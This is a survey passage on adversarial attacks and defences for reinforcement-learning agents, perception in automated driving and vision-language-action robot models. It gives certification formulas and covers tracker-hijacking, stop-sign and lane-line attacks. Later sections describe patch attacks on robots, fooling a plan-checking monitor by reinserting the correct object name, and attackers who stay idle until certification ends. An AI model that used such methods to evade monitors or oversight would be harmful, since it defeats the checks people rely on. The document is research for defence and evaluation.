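An evaluation that stopped at the attack seeking the largest action change would have found no weakness in the second row's agent. The third row's agent comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, which trains the agent and its attacker in turn and gives the agent a memory. Because results vary a lot between training runs, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. That agent withstood hundreds of attackers of six kinds, but Sun and colleagues' attack later reduced its score to 220.

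The result in the last row may be overturned in the same way. There are already signs of this on Hopper, where an agent trained against the director scored 2,521 against the director but 1,529 against the older learned attacker. On HalfCheetah, the older attacker also hurt an ordinary agent more, cutting its score to −660, while the director cut it to −356.

### Certifying a whole episode

A guarantee on total reward would hold against every attack within a given budget, including new ones. Randomized smoothing seems well suited to providing one because it makes no assumptions about the network. One could add Gaussian noise to each observation the agent receives, treat all the observations in an episode as one long input, and apply the certificate that Cohen and colleagues proved for images.

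That certificate is valid for a static attacker, who fixes every perturbation before the episode starts. The noisy inputs then have the same distribution as without the attack, shifted by a fixed amount, and the proof depends on this. An attacker who watches the episode can do more, because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise. Suppose the first observation is 0, and the agent goes right if its noisy version is positive and left otherwise. An attacker who sees the agent go right knows that the first noise was positive, and can perturb the second observation only in that case. The attack then shifts only half of the distribution, so the proof no longer applies.

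Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, repaired it. They call an attacker who reacts in this way adaptive, which is not the usual sense of the word in this field. Their budget B covers the whole episode:

√( |δ₁|² + |δ₂|² + … + |δ_T|² ) ≤ B.

The attacker may spread it evenly or spend it all on one decisive frame. Suppose the agent, with its noise of standard deviation σ, wins with probability p when nobody attacks it. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any such attack it still wins with probability at least

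Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

This is the formula for a single image, with the episode's budget B in place of the size of one perturbation. An agent that wins 99% of games without an attack wins at least 90.8% when B equals σ and at least 63% when B is 2σ.

A two-step game suggests why reacting to the noise doesn't help the attacker in the worst case. The attacker has to choose δ₁ before the first noise affects anything, so the budget left for the second step, √(B² − |δ₁|²), doesn't depend on that noise. The attacker can still choose the direction of δ₂ after seeing the agent's first action, but Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst possible game is equally bad for any direction. Kumar and colleagues' full proof shows that the worst case is a game decided by one number in the first observation, with an attacker who uses the entire budget to change that number.

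For games with more than two outcomes, the method applies the formula to the chance of exceeding each possible score and combines the results into a lower limit on the average score. These chances were estimated from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. The agent adds noise only once per step and needs no vote, so playing takes hardly any extra computation.

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: a single round of Pong (about 100 steps), 250 steps of the road-crossing game Freeway, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a weak car up a hill. In Pong and the pole task, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under attack. The attack saved its perturbation budget for steps where, by the agent's own estimates, a wrong action would do the most harm. Smoothed agents scored much higher under attack than their certificates guaranteed,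 and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. In a full game of Pong, the certificates did not scale with the game's length.

The shared budget also makes it hard to cover an attacker who changes every frame slightly. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 1/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, and doing so for 100 frames brings the total to 3.3. To guarantee that an agent with a 99% win rate still wins more than half its games, σ would have to exceed 1.4, more than the full range from black to white. Zhang and colleagues' proofs for individual actions cover this attacker in Pong, but not one who makes a single large change at the decisive moment.

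*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both individual actions and total reward. For actions, it smooths the agent's estimates of future reward around each state the agent passes through. For total reward, one method smooths the whole run, and another combines smoothing at each state with an adaptive search to get tighter limits. The paper uses these certificates to compare several existing training methods, including adversarial training, on two Atari games, a highway driving task and the pole task.

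## 2019 to 2025: image-level scores compared with what a car does

In most cars with automated driving features, several programs work between the camera and the wheels. A detector finds objects in each frame, a tracker links those detections over time, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Researchers often test an attack on the detector alone and report the share of frames in which it fails. That share can be a poor guide to what the car does, because the later programs may correct the detector's errors or make them worse.

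Most of the attacks in this section use visible stickers, posters or painted lines, so they provide little evidence about how a car would respond to a change of 8/255 per pixel. They are useful here because researchers measured both the errors on single images and the downstream effects on the driving system.

### Errors that a tracker absorbs

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied a common type of tracker. It keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and matches the prediction to a nearby detection. It starts tracking an object after six frames of detections and drops it after 60 frames in a row without a match. (These are recommended settings for video at 30 frames a second.)

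An attack that only hides an object must therefore work for two full seconds, or 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues say that such an attack needs a success rate above 98%, because even one failure in 60 frames would lower the rate to 98.3%. Even at that rate, the attack would last through a given two-second stretch only 36% of the time if failures were independent. The best road test they cite had a success rate of 72%.

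Their own attack exploits the tracker's velocity estimate. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector report a box slightly to one side of the car instead of on it. The box is close enough that the tracker matches it to the car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the predicted position keeps drifting, and the correct detections no longer match it. The false track can last another 60 frames, while the real car stays untracked for six. A parked car could seem to pull out, or the car ahead could seem to leave the lane.

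In 20 video clips, this attack almost always worked after fooling three frames in a row. Hiding the object worked at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted the full 60 frames. A per-frame test would score three fooled frames out of 60 as a 5% success rate, so it understates the danger of moving an object and overstates the danger of hiding one.

Jia and colleagues edited recorded video and counted an attack as successful when the tracker lost the object, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car would have crashed. The car ahead would be missing from the tracker's output for only 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels less than three metres in that time.

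### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car fail to stop. They printed full-size signs with the patterns from three attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then randomly deleted stop-sign detections in a driving simulator to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and ordinary controllers. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

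They tested five pairings of an attack with a detector. Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign about 45% of the time, and the most successful did so 71% of the time. None caused a violation at any speed at which the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign.

The 71% figure is misleading even as a measure of the detector's errors. It averages nine distance ranges. In the five beyond 20 metres, the detector missed every sign, with or without the pattern, and the calculation counts those misses as successes for the attack. By the same calculation, a sign with no pattern would score 66%.

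The attacks often failed at closer range, where the car had to start braking. The car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, one attack lowered a detector's success rate only from 100% to 90%, so the tracker was still following the sign at that point.

Wang and colleagues identified two design faults. The first concerns the size of the sign in the picture. To make a pattern work at many distances, attackers optimise it over many image sizes, and earlier attacks had sampled these sizes evenly. But a sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

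s = fL/D,

where f is the camera's focal length. As a car drives from 40 metres away to 20, the image of the sign doubles in size. The next doubling takes only 10 metres. At a steady speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so an attack should give small sizes more weight.

The second fault was choosing the range of distances without considering the car. Hiding the sign is pointless when the car is too close to stop or the sign is too far away for the detector to find. Wang and colleagues limited their attack to the distances in between and called the improved method SysAdv. The table gives averages for the three pairings they improved.

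| Attack design | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected sizes | 57% | 40% | 20% |
| Corrected distances | 60% | 47% | 28% |
| Both corrections | 73% | 69% | 72% |

With both corrections, the score over all distances rose by 18 percentage points, while violations rose by about 70. (At one of the six combinations of pairing and speed, the attack also needed a smoothing term to cause any violations.)

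One of the original attacks did cause violations in a further test at 35 mph. When the car braked gently, violations occurred in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another, but none occurred when it braked hard. An earlier attack that used a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the SysAdv version raised this to 82%.

The simulation may also understate the danger, because it deleted detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes a tracker more likely to drop an object.

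### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Several of the same researchers then tested the three attacks on four recent commercial car models from leading US brands. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) presented the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at a security conference in February 2025. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the patterns against two public detectors and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars.

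The researchers drove each car at 5 mph across a rooftop car park and checked whether it displayed the sign when the driver would need it. The test did not measure whether the car braked. They tried 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign type, with three runs each. The attack failed in every run for 28 combinations and worked in every run for the other two. In both of those, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car.

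The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers' transfer tests. Those earlier scores did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with a reported transfer rate of 90% failed on every car, while the one with a rate of 19% fooled one car in all three runs of one combination.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second. They kept it for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, until the car passed the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car display a fake sign, it needs to succeed only once. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, the chances are

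hiding: xᵐ, faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time, although both have an average per-frame score of 50%.

They applied this formula, adjusted for distance and speed, to attacks designed with full access to the detector. The success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. The second method could also create fake signs, with an estimated success rate of 88%. The formula treats the moments as independent. If success at one moment makes success at the next more likely, hiding is easier than these figures suggest, and faking is harder.

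Memory does not explain the stop-sign results well, however. The only car the attacks fooled stores stop signs, and the only car that does not store them withstood all six attacks on it. Poor transfer seems a simpler explanation. The low speed also made the signs harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect each sign.

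### Lane detectors in the wrong order

Image-level scores can also rank models wrongly. Sato and Chen (2021) compared four kinds of lane detector in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. SCNN classifies every pixel, UltraFast picks one point per row of the image, PolyLaneNet fits curves, and LaneATT adjusts straight template lines. The usual accuracy score is the share of points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position.

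They then connected each detector to the steering controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and simulated driving on 20 recorded stretches of highway. As the simulated car moved off the recorded path, they warped the images to show the road from its new position. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, it pushed the car at least 0.735 metres to the intended side, enough to touch the lane line. The table shows results for an attack that paints a line on the road.

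| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Car off course, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 20% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 30% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 25% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 5% | 30% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy with and without the attack but was the easiest to push off course. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack and was the hardest to push off course. Its lines were often more than 20 pixels off but still ran parallel to the lane, which is good enough for steering. The accuracy score also weights distant and near points equally, although near points matter more for steering control.

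The accuracy figures came from a different set of images than the driving results, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. PolyLaneNet also tends to predict straight lines, which helps on highways.

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, used the same data for both measurements. They labelled the lane lines in 100 one-second clips and measured the car's largest distance from the lane centre in a closed-loop simulation of each clip:

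max over t of |Lₜ − Cₜ|,

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t and Cₜ is the lane centre. They then calculated how this deviation correlated with two image-level scores, accuracy and F1, which combines missed lines and false ones.

Without an attack, all eight correlations between score and deviation from the centre (two scores for each of four detectors) were between −0.55 and −0.65. A negative correlation means that the car stayed closer to the centre in clips with higher scores. Unless Sato and Chen reversed a sign without mentioning it, their result therefore supports the usual scores for ordinary driving. They instead take it to suggest that improving those scores may have made driving worse.

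The scores were less useful for choosing between detectors. SCNN had 93% accuracy and PolyLaneNet 78%, but their average deviations were almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.20 metres. A controller that shrinks small deviations could produce this result.

Under attack, the correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.08. Sato and Chen describe the relationship as not statistically significant, although their table marks three of the eight correlations, between −0.24 and −0.28, as significant. The usual scores were weak predictors of deviation at best. PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score under attack but the smallest average deviation, 0.38 metres. LaneATT had the largest, 0.72 metres.

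Running a closed-loop simulation for every clip is slow, so Sato and Chen proposed a substitute that needs only one frame at a time. The detector finds the lane lines in that frame, and the controller steers by them for one step. The simulated car then follows the true lane centre for several more steps, without more images. The score is the largest deviation divided by the number of steps. For every detector, the score's correlation with the full closed-loop measure was at least 0.38 without an attack and at least 0.93 under attack.

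Without an attack, the substitute had a correlation of 0.93 for SCNN, but its correlations of 0.38 to 0.54 for the other three detectors were weaker than those of plain accuracy. Under attack, Sato and Chen calculated it on images from the attacked drive, which showed the road from where the attack had already pushed the car. They had to run the closed-loop simulation to get these images, so the high correlations under attack don't show that a fixed batch of images would have been enough.

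### Scores for driving planners

Many newer driving systems use one network that turns camera images into a planned path. The traditional open-loop score for such a planner is the distance between its path and the one a human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that this score penalises reasonable alternatives. A 2024 study by Zhiqi Li and others found that a small network given no camera images, only the car's own speed and acceleration, could match the best open-loop results on a popular dataset.

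*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes. For seven planners, it reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, which was not significant, though the figures in its table give −0.14. The planner with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score.

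NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, simulates a plan for a few seconds and combines collisions, staying on the road, safety distances, comfort and progress into one score. This score was a much better guide to the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety results of the eight planners. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which multiplies a planner's score by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small delays add up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

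Eight planners is a small sample, and a planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, so the correlation might not hold for small changes to a single planner.

An open-loop test also cannot reveal a trade-off between completing routes and avoiding infractions, because it replays recorded drives, and the recording fixes how far the car gets. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners had almost the same closed-loop driving score, but one drove more aggressively and completed more of its routes, while the other committed fewer infractions.

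These comparisons measured ordinary driving, and there is less evidence about planners under attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) applies the small-norm threat model to driving, using a 20-step PGD attack on the front camera with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studied driving models that reason before they act and found that an attack's effect on safety depended on the model and the type of incident. When a car was already driving badly, an attack could prevent one kind of failure and cause another, so a larger error in the planned path did not always mean more incidents.

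The effect also depends on the shape of the road. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on simulated roads and varied their position and angle. Some patterns made cars crash on right turns, but the cars were much harder to disrupt on straight roads. Testing mostly on straight roads would have made the same attack look nearly harmless.

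## 2024 to 2026: robots steered by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". Developers take a model that already links images with text and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. At each step the model receives the current images and outputs the robot arm's next movement, usually as seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

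OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, divides the range of each number that describes a movement into bins and selects one bin, much as a language model selects its next word. It is therefore a classifier that runs repeatedly as the robot moves, although many wrong labels are harmless because neighbouring bins represent almost the same movement. Some newer models output continuous numbers instead. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, outputs eight movements at a time, which together take 0.4 seconds to carry out.

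Researchers mostly test these models in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks for a robot arm. They measure the share of runs in which the robot finishes its task within a step limit. This success rate therefore reflects how each mistake affects later steps.

### The first attacks

Taowen Wang and others published the first systematic study of attacks on these models in 2024. They used adversarial patches, which are squares with an optimised pattern that cover part of the camera image. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, and only its area is limited. In the LIBERO tests, it usually measures 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 5% of the area. One of the 2024 attacks makes the model's actions differ as much as possible from the correct ones, and another distorts only the three position numbers. Both need access to all the model's parameters.

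Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, repeated both 2024 attacks on OpenVLA and added their own, EDPA. EDPA requires only the encoders, the parts of the model that turn images and words into internal features. It generates a patch that moves the image features far from their normal values and disrupts their match with the instruction. Averaged over the four task sets, OpenVLA succeeded in 75% of runs without a patch, 53% with a patch of random noise, 3% under either of the 2024 attacks and 0% under EDPA.

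Newer models were more robust. EDPA cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 35% and π0's from 85% to 54%. Both models produce continuous actions and use a second camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues think the second view may help, though the models differ in other ways too.

### Small changes to every frame

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. They limited the perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of about 8/255 over the whole image, which is closer to the usual budget for image classifiers. The attacker can query the model and replace its camera image, but has no access to gradients. Each time the robot plans a new chunk of actions, the attack tries 16 perturbed images and uses the results to estimate which change moves the actions furthest from the original plan. In *Towards Safe World Models*,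 a review of such models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that accurate predictions alone do not show that a system is safe.

An attack lowered one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% on the LIBERO simulator, but only from 92.1% to 84.4% on RoboTwin, another simulator.

Random noise was surprisingly harmful. Two related models succeeded in about 98% of LIBERO runs without a perturbation, but in only 71.0% and 75.2% with random noise limited to the attack's budget. The attack itself reduced success to 61.5% and 66.1%, so noise alone produced about three quarters of the attack's effect. Robey and colleagues had found noise far less harmful to an ordinary image classifier. Noise may harm robots more because small error rates add up over their many decisions. The attack was also fairly weak, since a version with access to gradients reduced the two models' success to 49.2% and 52.8%.

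Action shifts, the differences between the actions planned with and without the perturbation, were larger in failed runs. This suggests that per-step error is somewhat useful for predicting failure, but drifting off course could also cause the larger shifts, because a robot already in an unfamiliar position may react more strongly to the next perturbation.

### Models that reason before acting

Some models plan before they move, which might help them ignore a perturbation. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares three models on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning step, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan in words, and RD-VLA passes its internal state through the same layers 12 times. The table shows success rates in per cent. Both attacks perturb the camera image within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

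| Model | No perturbation | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

The one-step figure for RD-VLA is not comparable with the others, because the attack used perturbations made for DeepThinkVLA. OpenVLA-OFT looks the most robust under the one-step attack but loses most of its success under PGD, so even a closed-loop test can overstate robustness if the attack is weak.

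The results are weak evidence about reasoning in general because there is only one model of each kind, and the models range from half a billion to seven billion parameters. Two experiments that each varied a single model are more informative. Switching off DeepThinkVLA's written plan made no detectable difference under noise. Running RD-VLA's loop 4, 8 or 12 times changed the effect of a perturbation on its actions by less than 1%, so the damage does not build up with each pass. Ranking the three models by how much success they lost also gave a different order from ranking them by how much a perturbation changed their actions at a single step.

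A monitor can check a model's written plan against the instruction it was given. Trinh and colleagues tested this by swapping the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan for another one. The check scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the attacker also put the right object's name back into the corrupted plan, the score fell to 0.493. They also report that combining this check with one for unusual actions never raised the success rate, but their scoring counted every flagged run as a failure, so the rate could not have risen.

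### Ordinary disturbances

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance that can occur without an attacker, including blur, misspelt instructions and delayed commands, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Success in undisturbed runs was a poor predictor of success in disturbed ones. Two models scored 95% without disturbances, but with them one averaged 57% and the other 50%.

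Some of these failures, such as those caused by delayed commands, cannot appear in a fixed batch. In the simulator, carrying out each command five steps late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 14.5%. Randomly dropping a fifth of its commands cut the rate to 64%.

However, some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs probably explains part of the overall loss. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 56%, whereas Trinh and colleagues measured 89% with σ four times as large. Even light JPEG compression, at quality 90, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 22.5 percentage points. Another model, π0.5, succeeded more often with five distracting objects in the scene (93%) than with one (75.5%).

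### What remains after the attack stops

A constant attack lowers a robot's success rate both by spoiling its current action and because earlier spoiled actions have left it in a situation it would not otherwise be in. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured the second effect separately. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with an EDPA patch in both camera views, which cut its success on LIBERO's long tasks from 91% to 9% when the patch stayed in place. They then took states from partway through the attacked runs, removed the patch, and let the same model continue with clean images for its remaining steps.

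To compare conditions fairly, Wu and colleagues had to restart the simulator from exactly the state they had saved. LIBERO's standard snapshots omit the gripper's internal command, the camera image at the moment of saving, and some settings for placing and rendering fixed objects. Leaving out the gripper's command could change the first action after a restart by 0.148 on a normalised scale. Leaving out the settings for fixed objects could change a pixel's value by 198 out of 255, even though the saved physics was identical. Wu and colleagues saved all of these and used only states from which a replay exactly reproduced the original actions and outcome.

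They also needed to know whether the patch did more lasting harm than any other disturbance would. For each attacked run, they therefore made four comparison runs of the same task:

- one with no disturbance;
- one with a patch of random noise, which hides the same part of the image;
- one with no patch but with an error added to the planned actions, in a new random direction each time;
- one with errors added in a single random direction for the whole run.

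The added errors were as large as those the adversarial patch caused at the same point in its run. Wu and colleagues measured that size by giving the model the same scene with and without the patch and averaging the absolute differences between the two actions.

Chunks were counted from when the patch took effect, defined as the first time it changed the planned actions, twice in a row, by more than a random patch does 95% of the time. The table shows the percentage of long-task runs that still succeeded after the disturbance stopped.

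| Chunks since the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Added errors, random directions | Added errors, fixed direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 95.7 |

All the undisturbed runs succeeded. After five chunks, or two seconds, 36.2% of the runs attacked with the patch could still recover, compared with 89.9% after random errors of the same size and 87.0% after errors in a fixed direction. These rates are based on 69 runs per condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the patch and the fixed direction is 38 to 62 percentage points. Recovery rates after five chunks were similar on a second task set, at 39.3% for the patch, 93.3% for random directions and 85.4% for a fixed direction. On the base OpenVLA model, which picks action values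 from bins, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points lower for attacked runs than for runs with a random patch.

A test that recorded only the size of the action error at each step would give the adversarial patch and the two kinds of added error the same score. The size of per-step errors can therefore be a very poor predictor of whether a robot will finish its task. (The match is not perfect, because the simulator cuts off actions beyond its limits, which may have shrunk some of the added errors.)

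Persistence does not explain the difference either, because errors in a fixed direction are more persistent than the patch's, and most of those runs recovered. The patch's errors had a cosine similarity of 0.81 from one chunk to the next, compared with 0.37 for a random patch. Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Much of the error in a random direction may go into movements that hardly matter for the task, which would fit Goyal's finding that random errors on robot-arm tasks mostly stayed about the same size. EDPA does not plan ahead, so an attacker who did, like the optimal attackers in reinforcement learning, might leave even fewer runs able to recover.

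"Recover" here means finishing within the remaining steps. No object left the workspace in any run, and every failure came from running out of steps, so some of the robots might have succeeded with more time.

The experiment used simulated robots, one type of visible patch and two models built on the same base, so it does not show that a change of 8/255 per pixel would leave a robot in equally bad positions. It also tested only the size of errors and how long they kept their direction. A per-step measure that gave more weight to errors in harmful directions or at critical moments might predict success much better.

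### Fine-tuning and the cost of delay

Xu and colleagues also tried adversarial training on OpenVLA's image encoder. At each step, they updated a patch to attack the current encoder, and trained the encoder to give patched images the same features that the original encoder gave clean ones. The average success rate under EDPA rose from 0% to 34%. It also rose from 3% to 22% under one of the two attacks from 2024 and from 3% to 39% under the other, although the encoder had trained only on EDPA patches. Without a patch, the success rate fell from 75% to 73%.

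The improvement was much smaller on the long tasks. With the new encoder, OpenVLA succeeded under EDPA in 61% of runs on the easiest set, compared with 82% without a patch. On the long tasks, it succeeded in 9% of runs, compared with 51% without a patch. If the test patches were designed for the original encoder, an attacker who adapted them to the new one could probably lower these rates further.

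Wu and colleagues measured how soon such a defence has to act. During an attack, they switched from the original OpenVLA-OFT to an adversarially fine-tuned version, leaving the patch in view. On the long tasks, 49% of runs succeeded if the switch came one chunk after the patch took effect, and 22% if it came after five. On the second task set, the figures were 86% and 45%. Without a switch, 8% of runs succeeded on the long tasks and 21% on the second set. Waiting the extra four chunks, or 1.6 seconds, roughly halved the success rate, though each figure comes from fewer than 30 test runs, repeated with three training seeds. Training on states that earlier attacks had led to worked no better than training on ordinary recordings with patches added.

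### Detecting a patch from the robot's own position

A patch can alter the camera images but not the readings from the robot's joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use those readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and compare this with where the encoder's features look most like a robot. Many patches create robot-like features where there is no robot. If the two locations are too far apart, the defence hides the parts of the image most responsible from the encoder, until the mismatch falls below a threshold or it reaches its limit on how much it can hide.

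On single frames, the detector's average score was at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect, for each of seven patch attacks on OpenVLA. In closed-loop tests, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 10% of attacked runs without the defence and in 42% to 75% with it, depending on the attack and task set. Without a patch, it succeeded in 53% to 78% of runs, and the defence barely changed that.

Wang and colleagues then adapted one of the 2024 attacks to evade their detector. Patches that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one attack on one task set, and Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the detector would also miss a patch that distorts the model's perception of an object but not of the robot.

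They also ran a small test in which a real robot arm had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

### Attackers who wait until the test is over

All of these success rates come from a limited number of test runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that such a record cannot put an upper limit on later harm if an attacker keeps access to the system. If an evaluator certifies a robot once its failures seem rare enough and then stops watching, an attacker who does nothing until then leaves the same test record as no attacker. A longer or stricter test does not help, because the attacker still does nothing that it could detect.

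Let p be the robot's failure rate when left alone and v its failure rate under attack. If the test certifies an unattacked robot with probability at least 1 − γ, and certification allows H unwatched runs, the attacker can cause an average of at least

H · (v − p) · (1 − γ)

extra failures. On the long tasks, the patch used by Wu and colleagues raised the failure rate from 9% to 91%. With these rates and γ = 5%, the formula gives 78 extra failures in 100 runs and 7,790 in 10,000.

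The result depends on the attacker knowing when certification has happened, and on the evaluator being unable to withdraw it. Singh also analyses a monitor that keeps counting failures and shuts the system down permanently when there are too many. If p₀ is the failure rate that the monitor treats as normal and α is the allowed chance of a false alarm, the number of failures above that rate is at most

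√( ½H · [ ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀) ] ) + 1.

With p₀ = 9% and α = 5%, this comes to about 24 extra failures in 100 runs and 272 in 10,000, whatever the attacker does. But the monitor needs a reliable record of failures, and it cannot undo harm done before the alarm.

Singh tested the monitor on software agents doing simulated banking tasks, with an attacker who knew the monitor's rule. The monitor reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, partly because it shut the agents down after an average of 12 tasks. Other experiments used simulated robots controlled by language models, but none used a vision-language-action model.

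A proof that covers every perturbation within a budget avoids this weakness, because it holds whenever the attacker acts. Such proofs are still rare for vision-language-action models. Wang and colleagues cite one certified defence, CertVLA, which hides different parts of the image in turn and checks that the resulting actions agree. It must run the whole model several times for each decision, which adds substantial computation.
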